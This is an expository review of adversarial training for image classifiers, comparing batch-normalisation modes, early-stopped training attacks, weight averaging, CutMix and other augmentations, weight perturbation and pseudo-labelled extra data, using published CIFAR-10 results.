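SiLU has the highest score in both columns, although it produces negative outputs for negative inputs. Its gain without extra data, 0.6 points (0.8 in the paper's text), is barely above the noise, and its gain of 1.1 points with extra data is clearer. Softplus, which helped the ResNet-18, scores slightly below ReLU here. GELU helps only with extra data. Smoothness alone doesn't predict which function will do well, and Gowal and colleagues still consider ReLU a good choice.

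### Batch normalisation and warm-up

Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance. In "train" mode these come from the current batch, and the layer also updates a running average of them. In "eval" mode the layer uses the running average, as it does at test time.

Adversarial training can run batch normalization in either train or eval mode while it searches for adversarial examples. In train mode, each PGD step adds its statistics to the running average. With ten steps, ten of the eleven updates per batch come from images the attack hasn't finished changing, and one comes from the finished adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues argue that this blurs the statistics the network later uses at test time.

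Eval mode gave higher clean accuracy than train mode on all six architectures tested, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Clean accuracy can vary by more than a point between runs, so one gain of this size could be luck, but six out of six are unlikely to be. Under AutoAttack, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so eval mode seems to improve clean accuracy without measurably reducing robustness.

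Warm-up did not improve robust accuracy in these experiments. Pang and colleagues raised either the learning rate or ε gradually from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. On both networks, all six variants scored between 0 and 0.5 points below the default under AutoAttack.

### Stopping the training attack early

Another trick shortens the training attack, which the settings so far leave unchanged. The algorithm stops soon after the network misclassifies the image, instead of always taking ten PGD steps. The idea is that the most damaging examples are too hard to learn from and hurt clean accuracy more than they help. Pang and colleagues tested a 2020 version by Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues, called friendly adversarial training.

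Suppose PGD is perturbing a photograph of a cat, and the network first classifies it as a dog after three steps. With a tolerance of zero, the attack stops there, and the network trains on an image just across the decision boundary. With a tolerance of one, the attack takes one more step, while the full attack would take seven more and push the image much further into the wrong class. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, an attack with a tolerance of zero doesn't change it at all. Early in training, the network misclassifies many images, so it learns from a larger share of nearly clean ones.

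The tolerance increases by one step at two points during training. Pang and colleagues tried three timings:

| Epochs at which tolerance rises | ResNet-18: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ten-step attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
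| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

With this trick, all six networks lose at least 1.9 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though PGD-10 makes it look excellent. When the tolerance rises at epochs 40 and 100, the ResNet-18 gains 4 points of clean accuracy and loses less than half a point of robust accuracy under PGD-10, which is within the noise, but it loses 2.5 points under AutoAttack. The WRN-34-10 with the latest timing loses 0.2 points under PGD-10 and 2.4 under AutoAttack.

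The ordinary ResNet-18 scores 5.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. For the early-stopped versions, the difference is 6.0 to 7.2 points. These networks resist the kind of attack they trained on better than they resist attacks in general, which can also happen when the training attack uses a margin loss. The gap is too small to call severe gradient masking, and the networks are still fairly robust. But a researcher who tested only with PGD-10 would conclude that the trick raised clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, when it actually moved the network to another point on the usual trade-off between the two.

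Training with fewer attack steps gives a similar result. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with four larger PGD steps instead of ten. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 87.98%, but robust accuracy under their strong attack fell from 50.80% to 47.91%. With sixteen steps, robust accuracy was 51.31%, half a point higher than with ten, but training took considerably more computation.

Figures that Ghiasi and colleagues take from a 2021 comparison show a similar trade-off for friendly adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 1.9 points above that of plain adversarial training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.0 point lower. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 6.6 points and the loss 3.9. The method doesn't always produce low robustness, though. Pang and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 published by the method's designers that scores 53.51% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy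 is only 84.52%, so it also trades clean accuracy for robustness.

### Why the gains don't add up

If Softplus adds half a point and label smoothing adds another half, using both should add a whole point. Pang and colleagues trained several combinations on the WRN-34-10, so it is possible to compare their scores with the sum of the separate effects:

| Change to the default (52.19) | Expected from the sum | Measured under AutoAttack |
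| --- | --- | --- |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.1 | 53.25 | 53.01 |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.1, eval mode | 52.99 | 52.21 |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.2 | 53.51 | 52.91 |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.2, eval mode | 53.25 | 52.10 |

Combining the changes always gives less than the sum of their individual gains. With all three changes and a smoothing of 0.2, the network is slightly less robust than the default, although its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher. On the larger WRN-34-20, no combination differs from the default by more than 0.4 points.

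Combined tricks may gain less than the sum of their separate gains because they overlap, for example if smoothing the labels and smoothing the activation both make the loss surface gentler. But noise alone would also produce this shortfall. Each separate gain is measured against the same single baseline run, so if that run scored 0.2 points too low by chance, every gain is 0.2 points too large, and the sum of three gains is 0.6 points too large. Researchers also tend to combine the changes that scored well, whose gains are the most likely to have been inflated by luck. Adding up small gains from separate experiments is therefore an unreliable way to predict a combined score.

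Weight decay is the exception because its effect in this setup is much larger than the noise. Pang and colleagues also tested it on two faster training methods. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points with one method and 1.4 with the other. Label smoothing of 0.1 added another 0.4 and 0.3 points, respectively.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) still uses these defaults: batches of 128, SGD with momentum, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and, for some experiments, the 110-epoch schedule of Pang and colleagues. For comparisons with other methods, it uses 200 epochs because those methods do.

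The best weight decay can be very different without adversarial training, and it can also depend on the attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) varies weight decay from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² for classifiers that behave like ordinarily trained ones, with clean accuracy of up to 95%. Against adversarial examples made on another network, robust accuracy was 41% at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 0% at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the value that works well in adversarial training. Against attacks that only query the classifier, robust accuracy was 26% and 28% at the same two values.

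The table below compares each change with the thresholds of 0.65 points for Pang and colleagues and 0.5 points for Gowal and colleagues. Unless the table gives another measure, changes are in points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack or the similar attack that Gowal and colleagues used.

| Setting | Change in robust accuracy | Larger than noise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay, 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | +5.8 (Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10); +0.1 (Gowal and colleagues) | Yes in one study, no in the other |
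| Weight decay, 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | +5.1 | Yes |
| Adaptive instead of fixed weight decay | +4.8 (Ghiasi and colleagues) | Yes, but over a weak baseline |
| Batch size 128 to 512, same learning rate | −2.9 and −6.4 (PGD-10) | Yes, a loss |
| Batch size 128 to 512, scaled learning rate | −0.2 and −1.1 (PGD-10); +0.9 (Gowal and colleagues) | Inconsistent |
| SGD to Adam | −4.5 and −5.7 | Yes, a loss, with little tuning |
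| Label smoothing, 0 to 0.2 | +0.7 and +0.8; +0.5 (Gowal and colleagues) | Borderline |
| ReLU to Softplus | +1.4 (ResNet-18, TRADES); +0.5 (WRN-34-10); −0.2 (WRN-28-10) | Only on the small network |
| ReLU to SiLU | +0.6; +1.1 with extra data | Barely; yes with extra data |
| Batch normalisation, train to eval mode | −0.3 to +0.2; clean accuracy +0.9 to +1.9 | No for robust accuracy, yes for clean |
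| Warm-up of learning rate or ε | −0.5 to 0.0 | No |
| Stopping the training attack early | −1.9 to −2.8; clean accuracy +2.2 to +4.0 | Yes, a loss that PGD-10 mostly hides |

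## Weight averaging and data augmentation tested together

Combining techniques usually gains less than the sum of their separate gains. In 2021 one group found an exception when weight averaging and data augmentation together gained far more on their networks than the two did separately. Another group later got large gains from augmentation without averaging, so why the combination works is less clear than it first seemed.

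### A running average of the weights

Every training step produces a new set of weights θ. Weight averaging keeps a second set, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after each step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues from θ as usual, and only evaluation uses θ′. The decay rate τ sets how far back the average reaches. The average multiplies weights from k steps ago by (1 − τ)τᵏ. This factor shrinks to about 37% of its starting value after 1/(1 − τ) steps, which is 200 steps at τ = 0.995 and 1,000 steps at τ = 0.999.

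The averaging window's length in epochs depends on the batch size. For their largest networks, Gowal and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.995 with batches of 1,024 images and √0.995, or about 0.9975, with batches of 512. Both settings give a window of roughly 205,000 images, which is about four passes through CIFAR-10.

They also tested averaging alone on their default WRN-28-10, with plain adversarial training:

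| τ | Memory in steps | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No averaging | – | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65 | 58.37 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37 | 58.69 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10 | 59.14 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31 | 58.19 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21 | 57.16 |

Gowal and colleagues report that weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra data (τ = 0.999) and by 0.73 points with it (τ = 0.995). With extra data, τ = 0.999 made the network 1.25 points less robust than no averaging at all. That run had only 19,500 steps, so an average over about 1,000 steps covers 5% of it and may include weights that were still much worse.

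The gain without extra data is several times the spread between runs. The gain with extra data is less certain because it comes from the best of nine values of τ, and picking the best of nine could add almost 0.4 points by chance.

Averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint, because the averaged network stayed near its higher peak for about 25 epochs. It also reached about 50% accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training, long before the first drop in the learning rate, which is normally needed to reach that score.

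*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020), a slightly earlier paper, proposed weight averaging specifically to counter robust overfitting. Its method frequently copies the averaged weights back into the network during training, whereas the averaging used by Gowal and colleagues does not affect training.

### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

Data augmentation changes the training images at random, so the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 flips some images horizontally and applies "Pad & Crop", which adds a border of 4 pixels and then cuts out a random 32×32 region. Three stronger methods appear often in the literature:

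- **Cutout** covers a random square of the image with a uniform colour.
- **MixUp** blends two whole images, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- **CutMix** pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels by area. If a 16×16 patch of a dog covers a quarter of a cat photograph, the target is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog.

Adversarial training augments the image first and then attacks it with PGD. The opposite order works much worse because pasting or blending destroys part of the perturbation.

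All three methods help in ordinary training, but the first results with adversarial training were discouraging. Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp reduced robust overfitting but did not beat early stopping, and that combining them with early stopping added almost nothing. Gowal and colleagues tried other augmentations on the WRN-28-10, without averaging, and none of the ready-made recipes improved on the baseline of 50.80%. Only converting a random fifth of the images to grey seemed to help, giving 51.49%. Adding strong colour changes to this lowered the score to 49.51%.

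A year later, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found clear gains from all three methods. Sven Gowal and Timothy Mann worked on both studies, which used the same attacks for the final test. The new experiments differed mainly in combining augmentation with weight averaging.

### The MixUp experiment

Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that the benefit of weight averaging depends on the quality of the weights being averaged. With Pad & Crop, robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops, so the average soon consists mostly of overfitted weights. If augmentation prevents this fall, every set of weights in the average is about equally good, and averaging should improve robust accuracy more.

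MixUp was a useful test because it prevents the decline in robust accuracy without improving the peak. The experiment used a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten two-thirds of the way through, and tracked robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Without weight averaging, robust accuracy with Pad & Crop reached a high peak and then declined. It didn't decline with MixUp, but MixUp's best checkpoint was clearly worse than Pad & Crop's, so someone using early stopping would choose Pad & Crop.

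Averaging with τ = 0.999 reversed the order. The averaged Pad & Crop network lost robustness slowly after the drop. The averaged MixUp network dipped briefly, because the average still contained very different weights from before the drop, and then improved until the end of training. Under the stronger final attacks, it was about one point more robust than Pad & Crop. (The paper gives a gain of 0.91 points in one place, and figures that imply 1.18 in another.)

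The other augmentations follow the same pattern. The figures for Cutout, MixUp and CutMix are from an earlier version of the work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*:

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy falls late in training, without averaging | Gain from averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pad & Crop | Yes | 0.8 |
| Cutout | Yes | 2.1 |
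| CutMix, fixed patch size | No | 3.1 |
| MixUp | No | up to 5.8 |

Averaging therefore helps more with the two augmentations that prevent overfitting. But Rebuffi and colleagues report the largest gain, 7.5 points, with no augmentation at all, not even Pad & Crop, where averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. A network that sees the same unaltered images in every epoch should overfit the most, so averaging can evidently also recover some of the robust accuracy lost to severe overfitting.

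MixUp's earlier poor result came partly from the lack of weight averaging and partly from a setting that was probably too strong. MixUp blends two images using a weight λ drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. At α = 1.4, which Rice and colleagues had recommended, only about 12% are, so most training images are heavy mixtures. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell as α grew, with or without averaging, and that 0.2 worked best.

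### What does the average gain from augmented training?

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and it works best when they are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging, which combines many checkpoints from one training run, is a substitute that takes little compute.

To check that the checkpoints differ, the paper compared three from a single CutMix run without weight averaging. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. So late in training, robust accuracy stays flat while the set of misclassified images keeps changing.

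They also varied the decay rate τ. With CutMix, raising τ always improved robust accuracy, up to the largest value they tried. With Pad & Crop, robust accuracy peaked at τ = 0.9925, which averages over about 133 steps, and fell at higher values as more overfitted weights entered the average. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, although Gowal and colleagues did not see this drop up to τ = 0.999 in their shorter runs without extra data.

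The argument from ensembles to weight averages has a gap. Averaging weights gives the same result as averaging predictions only if the network's output is close to linear *in the weights* over the range being averaged. Rebuffi and colleagues rely on adversarially trained networks being locally linear, but that property is best known for changes to the input, not to the weights.

A direct ensemble of two separately trained CutMix networks reached 56.35%, which is 3.82 points more than one alone. Two Pad & Crop networks reached 55.69%, a gain of 1.25 points. These gains may not be comparable, because the single Pad & Crop score of 54.44% is the score the paper gives elsewhere for an averaged network, while the single CutMix score works out at 52.53%, which is far too low for an averaged network.

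That last figure does make it possible to set out the interaction for the WRN-28-10:

| | Without averaging | With averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pad & Crop | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 |

Weight averaging alone raises robust accuracy by 0.8 points, and CutMix alone lowers it by 1.1. Together they raise it by 3.8 points, although their separate effects sum to a loss of 0.3. A researcher who tested each change separately would have kept averaging and discarded CutMix.

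### How far the CutMix gain extends

Most comparisons of training tricks rest on one or two runs. Rebuffi and colleagues instead trained ten networks with each augmentation and report robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39% for Pad & Crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% for CutMix. The difference is almost seven times the typical chance difference between two single runs.

All the networks in the next comparison use weight averaging:

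| Network | Robust: Pad & Crop | Robust: CutMix | Clean: Pad & Crop | Clean: CutMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 50.52 | 52.28 | 83.12 | 80.57 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52 | 54.80 | 84.68 | 83.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 84.32 | 86.09 |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.13 | 58.09 | 84.89 | 86.18 |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69 | 59.25 | 85.80 | 87.80 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17 | 60.07 | 86.02 | 87.25 |

With CutMix, every wide network gains about 3 points of robust accuracy and some clean accuracy, rather than trading one for the other as usual. The ResNet-18 gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy. A small network seems to have trouble fitting patched images and resisting attacks at the same time.

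The gain doesn't depend on a weak attack. For the WRN-70-16 with CutMix, robust accuracy was 62.65% under the cross-entropy version of PGD. The targeted version lowered this to 60.07%, and Square Attack lowered it no further. Robust accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew, and adding attack steps beyond about 50 didn't change it. These checks usually expose gradient masking, and none showed any sign of it.

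On CIFAR-100, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 28.75% to 30.50% and that of a WRN-70-16 from 30.62% to 33.24%. The gain was 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet and 0.5 on SVHN. CutMix is a poor fit for SVHN because photographs of house numbers often show several digits, and a pasted patch can add another. Under the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, the two wide networks gained 3.6 and 2.2 points.

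The result changes when the training set also contains 500,000 outside photographs with pseudo-labels. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix then lowered the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised that of the WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They argue that real photographs are more useful than altered ones, and that a small network doesn't have the capacity for both. The large network's 0.7-point gain is about the smallest that would be unlikely to come from chance. Under the ℓ2 limit, CutMix improved both networks by about one point, so it doesn't always harm the smaller one.

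### Why pasting works better than blending

With weight averaging, the methods that cover or replace part of an image did better than MixUp, which blends two images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with windows about 20 pixels wide, which hide more than a third of the image, whereas MixUp worked best when it barely changed the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs intact low-level features, such as edges and textures. A patch leaves these features intact on both sides of its border, but blending disturbs them across the whole image.

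They also measured how much variety each method adds. For 10,000 augmented images, they found the most similar image among the original training images, the test images and the other augmented images. The most similar image was a training image for 96% of the MixUp images, 94% of the Cutout images and 84% of the CutMix images. CutMix therefore moves furthest from the original training set, though all three stay close to it.

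Learned policies choose from more kinds of image changes, such as rotation, contrast and shearing. AutoAugment searches for the combinations that give the highest clean accuracy in ordinary training. RandAugment skips most of the search and applies N random operations at a common strength M. In tests by Gowal and colleagues without weight averaging, AutoAugment scored 50.37% and RandAugment 47.37% at their default settings, compared with 50.80% for the usual flips and shifts. Only the drop with RandAugment is clearly larger than the noise.

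Rebuffi and colleagues first reported that AutoAugment and RandAugment lowered robust accuracy even with weight averaging, but their published version reports gains for both. AutoAugment combined with Pad & Crop reached 55.68%, and RandAugment reached 55.46% after a search over its parameters N and M, compared with a baseline of 54.44%. Learned policies hurt robustness when they are untuned and used without weight averaging, but not in general.

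Some augmentation operations do hurt robustness. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy on validation images by 5 to 7 points relative to the median operation, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4 points. These operations destroy the low-level features that patching preserves. RandAugment reached 56.51% without its three worst operations. Adding CutMix raised this to 58.09%, only 0.6 points above CutMix alone.

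Simple augmentation still accounts for most of the total gain. In the same experiments, a network without averaging scored 42.27% with no augmentation and 53.66% with Pad & Crop, a gain of 11.4 points. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods at increasing probabilities and found that the newer ones improved robustness only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations, and could reduce it when used alone.

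### Gains without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023) show in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that augmentation can greatly improve robust accuracy without weight averaging, so it does not help only by keeping the averaged checkpoints good. They argue that earlier augmentation methods failed because they had the wrong difficulty or too little variety.

They measure an augmentation's hardness with a network trained on unaugmented images:

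$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

The hardness of a transformation is the network's accuracy on the original images divided by its accuracy on the transformed ones, so a rotation that lowers accuracy from 50% to 40% has a hardness of 1.25. A separate network was trained on each of twelve transformations at up to seven levels of hardness. More hardness always reduced robust overfitting. Moderate hardness also raised robust accuracy, though it usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond a certain level, robust and clean accuracy both fell because the network could no longer fit the training images. That level depended strongly on the network. The best Cutout square was 8×8 pixels for a narrow WRN-34-1 and 20×20 for a ResNet-18.

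Increasing diversity did not have this drawback. At equal hardness, drawing from ten transformations instead of one improved both clean and robust accuracy, as did moving the Cutout square each time instead of always covering the same pixels.

From these results, Li and Spratling built an augmentation called IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"). It flips the image, crops a region and shifts it to a random place, applies one colour or shape change, and erases a random rectangle, each with its own probability. On a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and no averaging, the strong version of IDBH reached 50.74% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.99% at its last, compared with 48.21% and 42.46% for the baseline. Even the last IDBH checkpoint was 1.8 points better than the baseline's best checkpoint, and its clean accuracy was higher too. On a WRN-34-10, Li and Spratling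 report 55.83% for IDBH and 53.42% for ordinary augmentation.

AutoAugment did much worse in Li and Spratling's tests, which showed that PGD overestimated the robustness of networks trained with it. Under AutoAttack, its final accuracy was 48.71%, only half a point above the early-stopped baseline. Tack and colleagues had earlier reported that AutoAugment removed robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness.

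*AROID* (2023) trains a policy for augmenting each image alongside the classifier, using hardness and diversity as objectives. This avoids a separate policy search, which was not feasible for Li and Spratling at the scale of AutoAugment.

Li and Spratling also trained each network with weight averaging, following the method of Rebuffi and colleagues. Their results for the ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, are a second test of the interaction:

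| Augmentation | Robust overfitting without averaging | Effect of averaging on best checkpoint: robust | Clean | Effect on last checkpoint: robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip and Pad & Crop | 5.7 | +1.0 | −3.3 | +0.5 |
| Cutout | 1.4 | +1.0 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| CutMix | 1.7 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| AutoAugment | 0.4 | +0.4 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| IDBH, weak | 1.4 | +1.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
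| IDBH, strong | 0.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |

(TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength, without any search.)

At the best checkpoint, the interaction between weight averaging and data augmentation disappears. Averaging helps about as much with the baseline as with CutMix. It helps least with AutoAugment and TrivialAugment, although models trained with these overfit the least and should have benefited most if the interaction held.

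Other columns support the idea more. At the last checkpoint, averaging helped the overfitted baseline less than it helped every augmentation except CutMix. At the best checkpoint, averaging made the baseline more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 3.3 points, probably because the averaged model's robustness peaks earlier in training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of early stopping, since the checkpoints with the best robust and the best clean accuracy often differ. With CutMix, averaging improved both robust and clean accuracy.

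The two groups agree more closely on the combined result than on its cause. On a ResNet-18 with averaging, CutMix beat ordinary augmentation by 1.8 points in one study and 1.4 in the other. But Li and Spratling also found a 1.5-point advantage without averaging. Their CutMix runs overfitted by 1.7 points, whereas those of Rebuffi and colleagues stayed flat, so Li and Spratling's runs didn't meet the condition that was supposed to make averaging help.

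The studies used different networks, training losses and schedules, and neither group tested which of these differences matters. The interaction is well supported for wide networks trained for a long time with TRADES. It does not explain in general why augmentation helps, because a diverse augmentation of suitable hardness helps even without weight averaging.

### Do flat minima explain the gains?

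Weight averaging may also help by finding a flatter minimum, which should narrow the gap between training and test robustness. During training, the weights move around a minimum, and their average should lie near its centre. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) motivates averaging this way.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method by Wu and colleagues that disturbs the weights as well as the images, trains for flatness directly:

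$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size in each layer l to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes the method as penalising "the most offending local weight perturbation". Suppose two minima have the same loss but curvatures of 1 and 100 along some direction. Moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction adds 0.005 to the loss at the first and 0.5 at the second, so training with AWP strongly favours the first.

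The evidence that AWP improves robustness is good. In Li and Spratling's comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with AWP reaches 50.57% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 49.95% at its last, while plain adversarial training reaches 48.21% and 42.46%. AWP therefore raises the peak by 2.4 points and cuts the later decline from 5.75 points to 0.62.

Chen and colleagues' method, learned smoothening, smooths the weights by averaging them and the training targets by self-distillation. In self-distillation, the network learns partly from the class probabilities of two previously trained "teacher" networks, one robust and one ordinary, instead of from the labels alone. Li and Spratling list the method's robust accuracy as 49.87% at the best checkpoint and 49.72% at the last, so overfitting almost disappears here too.

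Chen and colleagues start averaging at the first learning-rate drop, exactly when overfitting begins. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) changed the starting epoch and the decay rate, and found that their full method no longer consistently prevented overfitting. Self-distillation with automatically chosen settings consistently prevented it and kept the gap between the best and last checkpoints near zero. In that comparison, the smoother targets seem to reduce overfitting more than the averaged weights do.

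The success of averaging is also weak evidence for flatness, because averaging can help even at a sharp minimum. If a single weight w has a loss of ½hw² and training makes it jump between 0.1 and −0.1, the loss is 0.005h at each position but zero at their average, whatever the curvature h. Averaging removes the jitter without finding a flatter region. This would explain why the averaged network of Gowal and colleagues did well early in training, when the learning rate was high and the weights were moving a lot. Rebuffi and colleagues' account, in which the average acts as an ensemble of different checkpoints, doesn't require a flat minimum either.

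If averaging and AWP worked in unrelated ways, their gains should roughly add up. Gowal and colleagues suspected that they overlap, and Li and Spratling's results with the weak version of IDBH support this:

| IDBH (weak) with | ResNet-18: best | ResNet-18: last | WRN-34-10: best | WRN-34-10: last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50.34 | 48.94 | – | – |
| Averaging | 51.73 | 49.88 | 57.70 | 54.10 |
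| AWP | 52.27 | 52.21 | 57.88 | 57.68 |
| Both | 52.46 | 52.52 | 58.16 | 58.13 |

On the ResNet-18, averaging adds 1.4 points to the best checkpoint and AWP adds 1.9, but both together add only 2.1. On the WRN-34-10, the model loses 3.6 points between its best and last checkpoints with averaging, but only 0.2 with AWP. Averaging reaches nearly the same peak as AWP with hardly any extra computation, provided that training stops in time.

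## More data and larger models, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Augmentation only produces variations of the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Adding new images, real or generated, has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 or 9 points with the same network. Larger networks add a few more points, but the computation they require rises steeply. On ImageNet, some of the tricks that work on CIFAR-10 make no difference, and the effect of others depends on the architecture and its starting weights.

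### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. They studied a simple problem with two classes and d features. Each feature has a typical value in one class and the negative of that value in the other, plus random noise. The learner has to infer these typical values from the training examples.

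Suppose there are 10,000 features, the typical values are +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 (made-up numbers). A single example has the right sign for only 58% of the features, but it still makes a good classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature of a new example by the same feature of the stored one and adds up the products. If both examples belong to the same class, the sum is 10,000 on average and typically varies by about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right.

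An attacker who can move every feature by 0.25 will push each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, which is enough to fool the classifier about half the time. The noise in the stored example mostly cancelled out on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can exploit all of it at once. If the classifier uses the average of 25 examples, the weights contain much less noise, so the attack lowers the sum by only 2,900 and nearly always fails.

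Schmidt and colleagues give bounds on the number of examples n that robust learning needs in this setting:

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

Here c and c′ are constants. The upper bound comes from averaging the examples, as above, and the lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, so robustness requires roughly √d times as many examples for a fixed ε.

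For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but photographs aren't noisy copies of two patterns, so this figure doesn't predict how much extra data CIFAR-10 needs. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a problem with two-valued features where robustness needs no extra data. Rounding each feature to its nearest allowed value removes a small perturbation completely, which may be why handwritten digits, with their nearly black or white pixels, are much easier to defend. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the adversarial training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the adversarial test images correctly. One would expect a gap like this, about 50 points, if the training set were too small.

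More data doesn't necessarily restore the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

### Pseudo-labelled photographs

Labels are expensive to collect, but robustness may not need many more of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error much as TRADES does to show that a network can learn stability under attack from unlabeled images.

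Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the extra images. These guesses are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it only labels unaltered images, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 96% of those right. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, self-training can achieve robust accuracy with only as many labelled examples as clean accuracy requires, as long as it has enough additional unlabelled ones. If half of the extra images are irrelevant, the method needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many images in total.

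Their extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. With 500,000 of them, robust accuracy reached 62.5% under the strongest PGD attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

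To test how much labels matter, Carmon and colleagues removed them from 531,000 extra SVHN images. Robust self-training still gained 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled images give over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

How many extra images are enough? Gowal and colleagues selected their own from the same collection. They removed duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, scored the rest with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring images for each class. A larger set therefore contains the smaller ones plus images that look less like CIFAR-10. They trained a WRN-28-10 on each set with plain adversarial training:

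| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| 200,000 | 90.95 | 57.29 |
| 500,000 | 90.68 | 59.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00 | 58.89 |
| 500,000, selected by Carmon and colleagues | 90.93 | 58.41 |

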